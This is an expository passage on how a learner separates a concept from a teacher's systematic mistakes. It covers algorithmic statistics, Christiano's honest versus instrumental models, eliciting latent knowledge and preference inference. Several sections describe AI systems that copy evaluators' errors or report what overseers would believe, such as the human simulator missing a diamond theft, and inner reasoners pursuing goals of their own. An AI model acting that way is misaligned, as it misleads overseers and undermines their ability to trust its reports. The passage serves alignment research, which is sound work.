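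Vereshchagin and Shen reach a similar conclusion in a different way. For a given number m, a program lists all strings of complexity at most m in the order in which it finds them. They divide the list into blocks whose sizes are powers of two, so a list of 13 strings would give blocks of 8, 4 and 1. The block that contains x is a model of x. For any other model of x, some choice of m gives a block that is about as simple or simpler, with a total description of x that is at least as short. But one can reconstruct the block from m and the leading binary digits of the number of strings in the list, and those digits encode information about which programs halt.

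They consider what this means for restoring an old recording with dust and scratches. The minimal sufficient statistic may be one of these blocks, and two different recordings may have the same one. They write that this "looks like a failure", since one might hope that the statistic would contain the original music and the general character of the noise, and that the rest of the description would list the individual scratches.

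### What the theorem does not assume

The theorem limiting the minimal sufficient statistic does not determine which strings exist in the world. Strings with a great deal of halting information do exist mathematically, including the antistochastic ones.

Another theorem shows that they are unlikely to arise by chance. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that if a string is chosen in advance, a program that uses coin tosses has a probability of at most about 2^−d of printing a string with d bits of information about it. For 30 bits, that is about one in a billion. The bound includes a constant that depends on the program, because the program could already contain halting information.

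Epstein goes further by assuming the Independence Postulate of the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Under this postulate, if one sequence can be defined mathematically in n bits, and another can be located in the physical world with k bits of directions, the two share fewer than n + k + c bits of information, where c is a small constant. The halting sequence has a short mathematical definition, so the postulate implies that nobody can find a string with much information about it in any easily described place. Epstein concludes that algorithmic statistics with unrestricted models does not study strings in the physical world.

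The postulate is a claim about physics and doesn't follow from the theorem. Epstein notes that it conflicts with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On that interpretation, measuring the spins of a million electrons creates some branch of the world in which the results spell out a long stretch of halting information. Someone can reject the postulate and still accept that most strings have nearly flat structure functions. The argument about Alice doesn't need the postulate, provided that a program of nearly the shortest length can imitate her in a reasonable time. This seems a safe assumption, since she labels each picture in a few seconds.

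Epstein also compares unrestricted models with theories that no observation could contradict. A model class is informative only if it could have done badly. For example, a Markov chain, which predicts each digit from the few before it, can't compress the binary numbers written one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on), although a short program prints them. The class of all finite sets never fails in this way on an ordinary string, so its success is not evidence. Epstein argues more generally that dividing data into model and noise requires substantial limits on the models and on how they are encoded. Practical work on minimum description length already imposes such limits.

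### Restricting the models

Vereshchagin and Shen study what happens when a model must come from a family fixed in advance. They require that

- a program can list the sets in the family,
- the family includes the set of all strings of each length, and
- one can cover any large set in the family with smaller sets from it, without using many more than their sizes make necessary.

One such family is the set of *Hamming balls*. A Hamming ball contains every string that differs from a central string in at most r places. It is a natural model of a message sent over an unreliable line, with the original message at the centre. It also suits a teacher who makes mistakes, with the labels a concept would give at the centre and r as the number of errors.

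The restriction excludes the trivial set of all quickly printed strings, because that set is not a ball. With the restriction, the structure function for Alice's 10,000 labels is no longer flat and bends at the ball around "dog" with r = 500.

However, each ball has the same total as its counterpart in ordinary Solomonoff induction: the ball of all label strings matches guessing, the ball around "dog" matches the concept with noise, and the ball that contains only her labels matches the labeller. The labeller therefore still wins. Hamming balls restrict the form of the noise, but they allow any labelling at the centre, including "dog, unless it is a husky in snow". To exclude that labelling, the designer would also have to restrict the centres to concepts that somebody might want to teach, which would require knowing something about such concepts.

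Many of the general results still hold under the restriction. A search for typical models still agrees with a search for short totals, and nearly every shape of curve still occurs within families that meet the three conditions, though Vereshchagin and Shen can prove this only with lower precision. Epstein doubts that this last result helps with real data, because the proof constructs a string to match a given curve using knowledge of which programs halt, so the string contains a lot of information about halting. He accepts that many ordinary strings might have such curves too.

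One of Vereshchagin and Shen's own examples suggests that at least some restricted families of models are informative about ordinary data. They choose a simple set of strings spread out so evenly that no Hamming ball of a certain radius contains more than a few of them, and then take a typical member. The set is an excellent model of that string, but any ball of that radius around the string takes about as many bits to specify as the string itself. The curve is therefore far from flat when Hamming balls are the only models, even though a random draw from a simple set almost certainly has little halting information. How informative restricted models are depends on the choice of family.

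### Strong models

Another repair allows any finite set as a model but requires a closer connection between the model and the data. Vereshchagin and Shen define the *total conditional complexity* of a model A given data x as the length of the shortest program that turns x into A and stops on every other input. A is a *strong model* for x if this length is small.

They illustrate the idea with a string that has a meaningful beginning and a random end. The natural model is the set of all strings of the same length with the same beginning. A short program can compute this set from the string by cutting off the end and listing every possible replacement, and this works for any input. Another program can compute a block from the list of strings of complexity at most m by running until the string appears and then printing the block that contains it. But an input with complexity above m never appears,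 so the program never stops. A program that produces the right block and always stops may have to be much longer.

This criterion separates natural models from blocks for at least some strings, which the ordinary measure K(A | x) can't do because it is small for both. The criterion therefore removes some models whose information is really about the halting problem.

Requiring a strong model, meaning one that a short program can compute from the data, doesn't remove Alice's mistakes, because her habits are as easy to compute from her labels as the concept is. The set that contains only her labels is a strong model, since a very short program turns any string into the set containing just that string. The trivial set of all quickly printed label strings is also strong, since a program of a few dozen bits can ignore its input and print the set.

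### The same labels divided the other way

Even if a designer declares that a hypothesis consists of a core and a correction, instead of trying to find the boundary between them in the data, the labels don't determine which rule should be the core. Reversing the answers on the same set of pictures turns "dog" into Alice's labels and her labels into "dog", so either could be the core.

Someone who took Alice's usage as basic would say that the rest of us apply her word correctly except to huskies in snow. Which rule has the exception depends on which usage the description takes as basic, as with "green" and "grue".

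Measuring information doesn't favour either order. Vitányi states a basic result called the *symmetry of information*. If c is the concept and ℓ is Alice's labelling, then up to a constant

K(c, ℓ) = K(c) + K(ℓ | c*) = K(ℓ) + K(c | ℓ*),

where c* and ℓ* are the shortest programs for each. Describing the concept first takes 1,000 bits, and then Alice's labels take another 2,000. Describing her labels first takes 3,000 bits, and if they have no shorter description, the concept then takes almost none. The total is 3,000 either way.

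An extra penalty on whatever comes second would therefore favour the wrong order, because it encourages the learner to put as much as possible into the core. With κ = 3, the total is 1,000 + 6,000 = 7,000 bits when the learner starts from "dog", and just over 3,000 when it starts from Alice's labels.

Algorithmic statistics contains the same ambiguity. Vereshchagin and Shen take a random string and compare two models, the set of strings with the same left half and the set with the same right half. Both are sufficient and equally complex, but they contain completely different information. With a time limit, as before, one sufficient statistic for Alice's labels fixes the concept "dog" and allows any correction of up to 2,000 bits. Another fixes her correction and allows any concept of up to 1,000 bits. The penalty requires the first division, but nothing in the theory distinguishes it from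 the second.

Calling the shorter rule the core does not reliably break the tie. "Dog" is shorter than Alice's labelling, but "furry with four legs" is shorter still, so it would become the core and everything else that makes an animal a dog would become a correction. Mistakes can also make a concept simpler. Suppose Alice teaches the word "fish" and applies it to everything that has fins and lives in the sea, including whales. Her rule is shorter than a biologist's, which needs an extra clause to exclude whales. Her labels follow her rule exactly, so the learner adopts it without any correction, and a penalty on corrections has no effect.

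The labels can't separate the Komondor rule from the husky mistake either, since both improve predictions of what Alice writes. In the table at the start of this section, we put the rule in the core and the mistake in the correction because we already knew which was true.

A designer could build some of that knowledge into the language of the core. Suppose the core can refer to an animal's body and ancestry but not to the weather. The rule about huskies in snow then has to go into the correction, and a κ above about 103 selects "dog" with Komondors, as intended. This works because the designer knows that snow does not change what kind of animal something is.

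The same restriction would fail if Alice mistook every husky for a wolf, in any weather. A rule for dogs must be able to mention breeds, as the Komondor rule does, so "dog, unless it is a husky" would be a legitimate core. To classify that exception as a mistake, the learner would need to know that huskies descend from dogs, that other people call them dogs, or why Alice confuses them with wolves.

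## Priors built on what the learner already knows

Anyone who begins Alice's lesson already knows a lot about animals, but the learner in the calculations so far knew nothing and had to describe every concept starting from pixels. A designer can give the learner similar background knowledge by measuring simplicity relative to a library B of programs it already has, such as programs that recognise kinds of animal. The *conditional complexity* of a concept c, written K(c | B), is the number of bits that a program for c needs beyond what it can take from B. The learner gives each hypothesis h the prior weight 2^−K(h | B).

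### Cheap concepts and cheap mistakes

Suppose the library recognises 4,096 kinds of animal, from "mammal" down to "husky". Picking out one of them takes 12 bits, and stating how often Alice slips takes another 8. Concept with noise then takes 20 bits instead of 1,000, and it overtakes guessing after 28 pictures instead of 1,400. Background knowledge like this probably explains much of the human pupil's speed.

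But the same knowledge can also shorten the description of the mistakes. If the library also includes a recogniser for snow, the rule for Alice's mistakes takes only about 30 bits, with 12 for "husky", 12 for "snow" and a few to combine them. The library might also contain a detailed model of people, built from long observation of how they see, think and speak. The hypothesis "whatever Alice would write" then takes 33 bits to pick Alice out of eight billion people and perhaps 27 to run the model of her on a picture. The total is about 60 bits, 40 more than the concept-with-noise hypothesis.

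| What the library contains | Bits for concept with noise | Extra bits to predict the mistakes | When concept with noise leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,400 to 7,000 pictures |
| Kinds of animal | 20 | 1,000 | 28 to 3,500 pictures |
| Kinds of animal, and snow | 20 | 30 | 28 to 105 pictures |
| Kinds of animal, and people | 20 | 40 | 28 to 140 pictures |

The second row assumes that the learner needs 1,000 bits to describe snow from pixels. After Alice's 1,000 pictures, the learner behaves like the human pupil only if it has that library. Yet the pupil knows what snow is and knows a lot about people, so concepts that take few bits to describe can't be the whole reason the pupil still thinks a husky in snow is a dog.

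A model of people is especially awkward because it covers all of Alice's mistakes, however intricate, and every word she might teach. If she teaches a hundred words, "concept with noise" needs about 20 bits for each word, or 2,000 bits in total, while "whatever Alice would say" still needs only 60 bits because each question already contains the word.

No choice of library changes the eventual outcome, because adding a library amounts to choosing a different universal machine, and the convergence theorem holds for every such machine. A library can postpone the change if it gives the concept a short description while the mistakes still need long ones. To choose such a library, the designer has to guess what the mistakes will be about.

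### Two ways to answer a question

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a version of this problem with questions and answers instead of labels. An AI system watches a video of recent events and answers questions in ordinary language about what happens next. It learns from answers people have given. The system contains a *world-model*, a program that works out what is going on.

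Christiano's *intended model* translates a question into the terms of the world-model and uses the world-model to answer it. His *instrumental model* uses the same world-model to predict what the people who supply the training answers would say. The two models give the same answer whenever those people are right, but if somebody has misled them, the instrumental model gives their mistaken answer while the intended model gives the true one.

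*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up by a collaborator of Christiano's, breaks both models into three steps. The world-model produces basic statements about the situation, a deduction procedure derives further statements from them, and a last step turns the result into an answer. The models differ only in the last step. The honest version has to interpret the words in the question. The copying version can treat the question as a meaningless string of characters, because it only looks for a derived statement of the form "a person asked q would answer a" and outputs a.

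In Christiano's illustration, the world-model takes a trillion bits, the last step takes 10,000 bits if it answers honestly, and 1,000 if it copies what people would say. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the instrumental model, which copies, by 9,000 bits even if the training answers contain no mistakes. Each predictable mistake in those answers would increase that advantage.

These figures assume the learner must write the honest step from scratch. A world-model that includes people should already contain much of what there is to know about their language, so the conditional complexity of the honest step might be far below 10,000 bits. The collaborator finds this very plausible, but gives two cases in which it fails. If the world-model describes people as networks of neurons, the meanings of words may be hard to find in it. Or the world-model may contain a usable account of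 how people put facts into words, but one that includes their mistakes, and the shortest way to reuse that account is to copy the mistakes too. The second case fits Alice, because a learner that reuses her notion of "dog" also copies the exception for huskies in snow.

### Making the honest answer pay for itself

Christiano proposed a way to remove the instrumental model's advantage. The world-model has to describe people anyway, and people mostly use words correctly. A learner that already knows what words mean therefore needs fewer bits to describe people, and this saving might offset the bits the honest step requires.

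1. Specify both last steps, for 11,000 bits, together with a world-model that has a gap where the description of people should go.
2. Fill the gap at random, again and again, until the honest step and the copying step give the same answers to a set of questions that people answer reliably.
3. Use the training answers to choose among the models that this process could have produced.

If only one in 2^10,000 random descriptions of people describes someone who uses language correctly, the agreement test in step 2 saves 10,000 bits. The total is then a trillion plus 1,000 bits, the same as for the instrumental model.

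By the symmetry of information, the saving can at best produce a tie. In Alice's case, describing either "dog" or "dog, unless it is a husky in snow" before the labeller adds nothing to the total.

To break the tie, Christiano suggested a second, more careful way of answering questions, using more evidence and help from other AI systems. The training data would include some questions that people ordinarily get wrong but the careful process gets right. A model that predicts ordinary answers would then fail on those questions. A model that predicts the careful process would still fit, but Christiano hoped it would take more bits to describe, perhaps 2,000 instead of 1,000. By his figures, the honest model would then lead by 1,000 bits.

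In Alice's case, a vet would relabel some of her pictures, including a few huskies in snow. The vet's own systematic errors would then matter in the same way as hers. Christiano's answer was to aim for labels with no errors that the model could identify as errors. Mislabeling an animal does no harm if it is so well hidden that neither the vet nor the model can see it.

### Ways to cheat the agreement test

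Christiano doubted that the details of the proposal would survive, and the follow-up gives reasons. It treats the problem as a contest in which a defender proposes a prior and an attacker looks for a dishonest hypothesis that scores at least as well.

A hypothesis can use any other condition in place of the agreement test, and most of the attacks exploit this. Stating the new condition takes some bits, but the hypothesis then needs fewer bits to describe a world-model that satisfies it. For example, the condition could be that the world-model predicts the bottom half of each training picture from the top half. Very few random world-models can do this, so the condition might save most of the trillion bits. An honest hypothesis could add the same condition to its own test. But a world-model that passes probably already contains people who use language correctly, so the agreement test saves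 few additional bits, fewer than the honest step adds.

One remedy is to apply the test to every possible input, so that the test carries no information about the training data. But nobody answers every possible question correctly, so the test has to be limited to questions that the person in the world-model ought to understand. The attacker can then fill the gap with a person who understands nothing, so the test covers no questions and the description passes automatically. The collaborator calls this the "rocks for brains" problem.

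This destroys the saving even if the description fits the data badly. The number of bits that a test saves is

−log₂ (share of prior weight that passes the test).

If a 100-bit description of a person passes, that share is at least 2^−100, so the test saves at most 100 bits instead of 10,000. The collaborator considers this problem basically fatal to the version that tests all inputs, and considers the half-picture trick equally serious for the original version.

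Smaller changes to the person can also help the attacker. The world-model might contain people who never do anything with consequences that are hard to work out, such as choosing to live for a million years. That world-model would fit all the training data and take fewer bits to describe than the true one.

The collaborator suggests limiting the test to "basic" facts, defined without reference to what anyone understands. This might work for many questions, but "Is this animal a dog?" looks as basic as any. If the test included huskies in snow, it would exclude every accurate description of Alice. A designer would have to know about her mistake to leave those huskies out of the test.

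### The human simulator and the direct translator

Even a learner that predicts Alice's labels perfectly may work out what kind of animal a picture shows before it works out what she will write. One could then leave the predictor unchanged and train a second program to read that first result. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this approach.

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show, and its reporter reads the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a fake screen in front of the camera. The predictor can forecast the picture on the screen correctly only if it has somehow represented the theft.

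Christiano and his co-authors represent the predictor's knowledge as a *Bayes net*, a network of variables linked by probabilities, and assume that people's knowledge forms another. The *direct translator* is a reporter that converts the predictor's variables into the terms people use, so it reports the theft. The *human simulator* is a reporter that works out what a person would believe after seeing only the forecast video and the actions leading to it, so it reports that the diamond is safe. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center, assumes that a direct translation exists, because both networks reflect the same reality, but the center's researchers do not know how to construct it.

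If the training answers contain mistakes, the human simulator fits them better than the direct translator does. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this case aside and assume perfect answers, which both reporters fit equally well. They then ask whether some penalty would make the learner choose the direct translator. They want a method that works however the predictor represents the world, so any failure they can imagine counts as a counterexample, even an unlikely one.

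The human simulator takes fewer bits than the direct translator if the predictor is detailed enough. The simulator has to contain a whole model of a person, but that model stays the same size however detailed the predictor is. The translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, and these definitions grow longer as the predictor becomes more detailed. If the predictor describes the world as atoms or fields, for example, a definition of "person" has to go through many layers.

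**Computation time.** The human simulator must reason through every question as a person would, whereas the translator can look up results the predictor has already computed. But a very large predictor might again make the translator slower. If the predictor has 10^13 variables, even a simple look-up may involve very many of them, while the reasoning people need for the training questions may be easy. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less conclusive, because harder training questions might give the translator a lasting advantage.

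A time penalty also has a merit that a length penalty lacks. The learner incurs it again on every picture, so it keeps pace with the evidence. Suppose each step of computation adds τ (tau) bits to a hypothesis's score, and the predictor has already identified the animal and the weather. Looking up whether the animal is a dog takes 1,000 steps, simulating Alice takes a million, and looking up the animal and then checking for a husky in snow takes 1,050. Over a large number of pictures, program length hardly matters, and the scores per picture are

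- 1 for guessing,
- 0.286 + 1,000τ for concept with noise,
- 1,000,000τ for simulating Alice,
- 1,050τ for "dog" with the rule about huskies in snow.

If τ is between about 0.0000003 and 0.0007, the concept-with-noise hypothesis beats both guessing and simulating Alice, however many pictures she labels. It beats the last hypothesis only if τ exceeds 0.0057, and at that value guessing beats them both. The time penalty can therefore exclude a slow simulation of the teacher, but not a quick rule that reproduces her mistakes.

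One could penalise a reporter for relying on variables the predictor computes late, since the predictor computes what happens to the diamond before what the camera will show. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a thief first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether it is. A reporter can therefore save time by answering "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so, but it then misses the theft.

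**Dependence on a model of people.** Other proposals try to detect the human simulator by checking whether it helps predict people. They give the reporter's program to a system that performs other tasks requiring such predictions, and penalise the reporter if the program helps. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, a simulator whose model of people is too scrambled to help with the other tasks. Unscrambling the model can be harder than learning to predict people from scratch. A reporter that passes the test may therefore be either a direct translator or a scrambled simulator. Scrambling presumably makes the program longer, so the test might still work if combined with a penalty on length, but the translator isn't guaranteed to be shorter than the scrambled simulator.

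A penalty that only breaks ties would not help with Alice, because the direct translator fits her labels worse from the start.

### Priors inside hypotheses

Christiano has also argued that a learner with a poor prior is likely to adopt a better one from among its own hypotheses. Suppose a designer chooses a programming language in which every character must appear ten times in a row. A program that takes 1,000 bits in a sensible language then takes 10,000. But a hypothesis can begin with an interpreter for the sensible language. An interpreter that would take 500 bits without the repetitions takes 5,000 with them, and the 1,000-bit program that follows needs no repetition. The total is 6,000 bits instead of 10,000, so the learner ends up using the sensible language.

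Christiano thinks the same happens with more ordinary universal priors. A random program is a poor first guess about the world, and an intelligent reasoner could improve on it before making any observations. For instance, the reasoner knows that it exists, so it can rule out worlds where no reasoner could exist. A program that carries out this reasoning is itself a hypothesis, and it gets more weight than a direct description of the data if describing the reasoner takes fewer bits than its better prior saves. If describing the reasoner takes 500 bits and specifying Alice's labelling under its prior takes another 1,000, the total is 1,500 bits, compared with 3,000 for a direct description.

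The learner's answers in new situations then depend on the reasoner's prior, which nobody has examined. Christiano worries that such a reasoner may be good at predicting the kind of data the learner receives but bad at answering the questions people care about. He also worries that it may have goals of its own and predict well only as a means to them, in which case its predictions could become harmful when nobody can check them. He considers both problems serious in theory but is unsure how much they matter in practice.

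His preferred remedy is to give the outer learner a prior at least as good, by our own considered standards, as any that a hypothesis could supply, so that an inner reasoner has no advantage. A limited library is vulnerable to the same problem. In the sequence setting, a short program that builds new notions from the pictures seen so far could discover snow by itself and undo the protection the designer gained by leaving "snow" out. A better prior does not stop the learner from predicting Alice's mistakes, and one that took full account of how teachers go wrong would help it forecast her labels even sooner.

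### Recording what people say separately from the facts

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves a result close to the convergence theorem without assuming a Bayesian learner. In its setup, an evaluator scores an AI system's answers. The system is *honest* if it gives the answer it considers most probable, and *robustly capable* if it gets the best achievable training score however its circumstances change. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system gives the answers that the evaluator believes, because an honest system would lose points each time the evaluator is mistaken.

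In a second theorem, the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A training method that is indifferent between robustly capable systems may still produce one that copies the evaluator. The theorem does not rule out methods that favour honest systems for some other reason, such as a prior or a penalty on internal computation. Both theorems assume that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, so they leave out the problem of translating between different sets of variables.

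*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model on evaluators of different reliability and telling it how reliable each one is. After training, people ask the model to meet the standard of an ideal evaluator. The training set could include Alice's hasty labels, her careful ones and a vet's. If mistakes become rarer as reliability increases, the model may extrapolate to an evaluator who makes none. However, Alice mislabels huskies in snow even when she is careful, and if the vet did the same, there would be no trend to extrapolate for that mistake.

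*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes changing what the data record. If Alice labels an animal as not a dog, the system would store the statement "Alice wrote that this is not a dog", with its source and date, rather than the fact that the animal is not a dog. Only direct measurements, computations that someone has run and proofs count as recorded facts. The system must separately estimate the probability that the animal is a dog. A component called the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might explain the record. For every claim someone has made, these must include the statement that the claim is true.

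This removes the penalty for honesty in Alice's case. The system can predict with near certainty that she will write "not-dog" while giving a high probability to the statement that the animal is a dog. Log loss applies to what she wrote, so the second answer does not increase the loss. Friedl and colleagues' first theorem depends on an evaluator who scores the answer itself, so it does not directly apply here, though they say their results extend to systems of this type.

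The design does not settle what "this is a dog" means inside the system, because Alice's labels alone cannot distinguish "dog" from "dog, unless it is a husky in snow". Bengio and colleagues expect the system to favor genuine facts because one fact can explain reports from many sources. They also rely on the structure of language to extend the distinction between facts and reports to new subjects. Both are assumptions that, they say, experiments must check. They concede that a system might hold beliefs it cannot express as statements, so the problem of eliciting latent knowledge remains partly unsolved.

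Measurements could help determine what a word means. If the record includes genetic tests of huskies photographed in snow, and the system connects those tests with the word "dog", Alice's version of the concept no longer fits it. Most words have no such test, so the system must rely on other people's reports.

Suppose nine other people label the same huskies "dog". Either Alice is mistaken, or all nine of them are. A universal prior hardly distinguishes these explanations, because once a program contains the rule about huskies in snow, "everyone except Alice gets this wrong" takes only a few more bits than "Alice gets this wrong". If the prior instead treats each person's misconceptions as independent and gives everyone a 10 per cent chance of being wrong about huskies in snow, it is 9^8, or about 43 million, times as probable that only Alice is mistaken as that the other nine all are. The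 nine labels are decisive only because this prior assumes something about how people come to make mistakes.

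## Modelling the teacher's aims and faults

The nine people who disagree with Alice help the learner only because its prior includes assumptions about how misconceptions arise. A human pupil also reasons about Alice herself, assuming that she is trying to teach something and asking what it is and what might make her get it wrong.

A learner can do the same if each of its hypotheses has two parts, an aim and a way of falling short of it. For Alice, the aim is a concept c, and the way of falling short is a *reporting rule* r, which turns the concept into the labels she writes. The learner weighs each pair (c, r) by its prior and by how well it predicts her labels. It then uses c to judge what a picture shows, and c and r together to predict what she will write. Concept with noise is the special case in which r is "write the label that fits the concept, but make random mistakes".

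Most research on this kind of joint inference concerns goals. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring what people want from what they do, and its simplest methods assume that people pursue their goals perfectly or with random slips. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student for whom this assumption fails. The student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The missed deadline isn't good evidence that the student wanted to lose sleep and hand the paper in late. People regularly underestimate how long their work will take, so the mistake is systematic rather than a random slip.

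### Many ways to split behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether behaviour alone could ever reveal a goal. Their observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer would add nothing. They work with three objects:

- a *policy* π, which gives the person's action in each situation,
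- a *reward function* R, which gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants it,
- a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill and biases.

A planner p and a reward function R fit the person if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy. The first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal. An assistant also cannot protect itself by acting cautiously, because whatever it does, under some reward function it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

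A preference for simplicity might seem to exclude such contrived planners. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it does not, using three splits that fit any policy:

- **Perfect pursuit.** The reward is 1 for exactly what the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- **Perfect avoidance.** The reward is −1 for exactly what the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.
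- **No goal.** The reward is 0 for everything, and the planner outputs π regardless.

In the first of these three splits, the student wanted to do exactly what they did and miss the deadline. In the second, the student hated every step and always chose the worst option, and in the third, the student wanted nothing. There is an argument that all three splits are simple.

1. Take the simplest pair that fits, and call its length L.
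2. A short program can apply that pair's planner to its reward function and print the policy. The policy therefore takes at most a few bits more than L.
3. Another short program can build any of the three contrived pairs from the policy.
4. Each contrived pair therefore takes at most L + c bits, where c is the length of these short programs.

Reversing both parts of a sensible pair gives another pair that fits. Its goal is the opposite of the original, and its planner seeks the worst result by that goal. Describing this pair takes only a few extra bits, for the two minus signs.

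Penalising computation time as well does not help, because the planner with no goal runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the goal and the planner to be about equally complex does not help either, because a hypothesis can use the planner with no goal in some situations and the planner that pursues its goal perfectly in the rest.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible split is more complex than the contrived ones. A sensible split has to state how strong each bias is, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Someone could reply that if people do represent goals and then plan, the shortest program for their behaviour may already contain the sensible split, which would then be about as simple as any other.

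Despite the theorem, the universal prior might still strongly favour the sensible split, because descriptions of about the same length can have very different probabilities. A difference of 30 bits changes the weight by a factor of a billion. But that preference would depend on a few bits that change with the choice of programming language, and no observation could correct it if it were wrong.

### From goals to labels

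The same splits exist for Alice's labels, with a concept in place of the goal and a reporting rule in place of the planner.

| Split | Concept | Reporting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect pursuit | Dog, unless it is a husky in snow | Write what the concept says |
| Perfect avoidance | Everything that Alice labels 0 | Write the opposite |
| No aim | Nothing is a dog | Ignore the concept and print Alice's labels |
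| Sensible | Dog | Write what the concept says, but 0 for a husky in snow |

The first theorem carries over, because a reporting rule can ignore the concept just as a planner can ignore the goal. The simplicity argument also carries over, since it requires only that short programs can combine the two parts and build new pairs from the result. The ambiguity between a concept and its correction is a case of this general result, and the reporting rule with no aim plays the same role as the human simulator.

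In the worst case, a pupil who sorts pictures by any fixed rule could be wrong about every picture, because the concept opposite to that rule also fits Alice's labels. A pupil who answered by coin toss would be right about half the time under any concept.

In the running example, the sensible split takes 3,000 bits, the same as perfect pursuit, so the conjecture that it is more complex does not carry over. Simplicity still gives the learner no reason to choose the sensible split.

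Perfect pursuit is a more serious rival for concepts than for goals. Hardly anyone wants to do exactly what they do, down to each missed deadline, so an observer could exclude such goals with a rule about what goals look like. But "dog, unless it is a husky in snow" is an ordinary concept with an exception, and people do teach words with exceptions. A goal is also usually much simpler than the behaviour it leads to, because one goal calls for different actions in different places. A concept and a set of labels both just sort pictures, so the learner can always take the labels themselves as the concept.

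### Normative assumptions

People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that they did not learn by observation. They call these normative assumptions: beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Psychologists call this a bias because they assume that nobody wants to pay according to a social security number.

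A pupil might make three such assumptions about Alice.

1. Her labels are right more often than not.
2. The weather does not change what kind of animal something is.
3. People confuse things that look alike.

The assumption that Alice is usually right excludes the reversed concept, under which she would always be wrong, but by itself it favours perfect pursuit, under which she is never wrong. Adding the assumption about weather excludes the exception for snow, so two assumptions are enough to recover "dog" here. If Alice mistook every husky for a wolf, whatever the weather, the pupil would also need the assumption about look-alikes and some idea of how common such confusions are compared with words that exclude one breed.

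With numbers for both, the pupil can do without a strict ban on weather. Suppose the pupil thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that Alice's word has an exception for huskies in snow, and a 20 per cent chance that she would take a husky in snow for a wolf. If she labels every such picture 0, the two explanations have weights of

0.99 × 0.20 = 0.198 for "dog" with a confused teacher, and 0.01 for the exception.

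The pupil gives "dog" a probability of about 95 per cent. Both explanations predict the same labels, so this probability stays the same however many pictures Alice labels. If her word did have the exception, the pupil would never correct its mistake.

Nobody has shown how few normative assumptions would be enough in general, and Armstrong and Mindermann leave this as the natural next step. A short list of assumptions may be enough for one kind of word and one kind of mistake, but each assumption has to be true of the teacher, and we cannot confirm that from her labels.

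They also suggest looking at the calculations inside the person's brain. In their example, a poker player with a strong hand calls instead of folding. She may want to win the money, and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the better hand. The two goals are opposites in this situation, but they lead to the same action through different calculations. An observer who could see which calculation she made would know her goal, provided the observer knew what each part of the calculation stood for. That is hard to establish for a human brain.

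### Learning biases and goals together

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn people's biases and goals together. They used simulated people in place of real ones, so that they knew the true goals. Each demonstrator moved around a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties, and each move could go astray. One demonstrator planned perfectly. Five others had biases:

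- two gave too much weight to immediate rewards, one of them foreseeing its own temptation and the other not,
- one looked only a few steps ahead,
- one was overconfident that its moves would succeed,
- one was underconfident.

Each also had a noisy version, making twelve in all. The learner received 8,000 demonstrations and modelled the demonstrator's planner as a neural network that took a map and a set of rewards and returned actions.

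All the methods that learned the planner assumed that the demonstrator planned the same way in every grid. That assumption alone was not enough, so the researchers tried adding to it in two ways. In one version, the learner knew the true rewards in 7,000 of the grids and had to infer them in the other 1,000. In the other, it knew none of the rewards but started from a network that had learned to imitate a perfect planner, and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The researchers scored each method by the true reward that a perfect planner would obtain by pursuing the inferred goal, as a share of the maximum.

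| What the learner assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator plans well, with random slips | 79.7% |
| Same planner everywhere, and many goals known | 89.5% |
| Same planner everywhere, and close to perfect | 86.4% |
| Same planner everywhere, and nothing else | 2.6% |

The learner in the last row found nearly worthless goals, but it predicted actions better than the learner that started from a perfect planner. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4 per cent of the perfect demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6 per cent for the other learner. Much as with Alice's labels, the learner that predicted better did not understand the goals better.

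The neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm. For the perfect demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1 per cent and the learner that knew many of the goals scored 86.9. But when the same demonstrator made random slips that the exact planner did not allow for, the planner scored only 8.7 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that learners would need a middle ground between learning biases from data and building in known ones. They tested only simple simulated tasks, and they considered it a strong assumption that a person has the same bias in many tasks.

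The assumption of near-perfect planning worked partly because goals were represented as rewards for squares rather than actions, so the learner could not adopt "do exactly what the demonstrator did" as a goal. Concepts have no such restriction, so assuming that Alice is nearly perfect would push the learner towards treating all her labels as correct.

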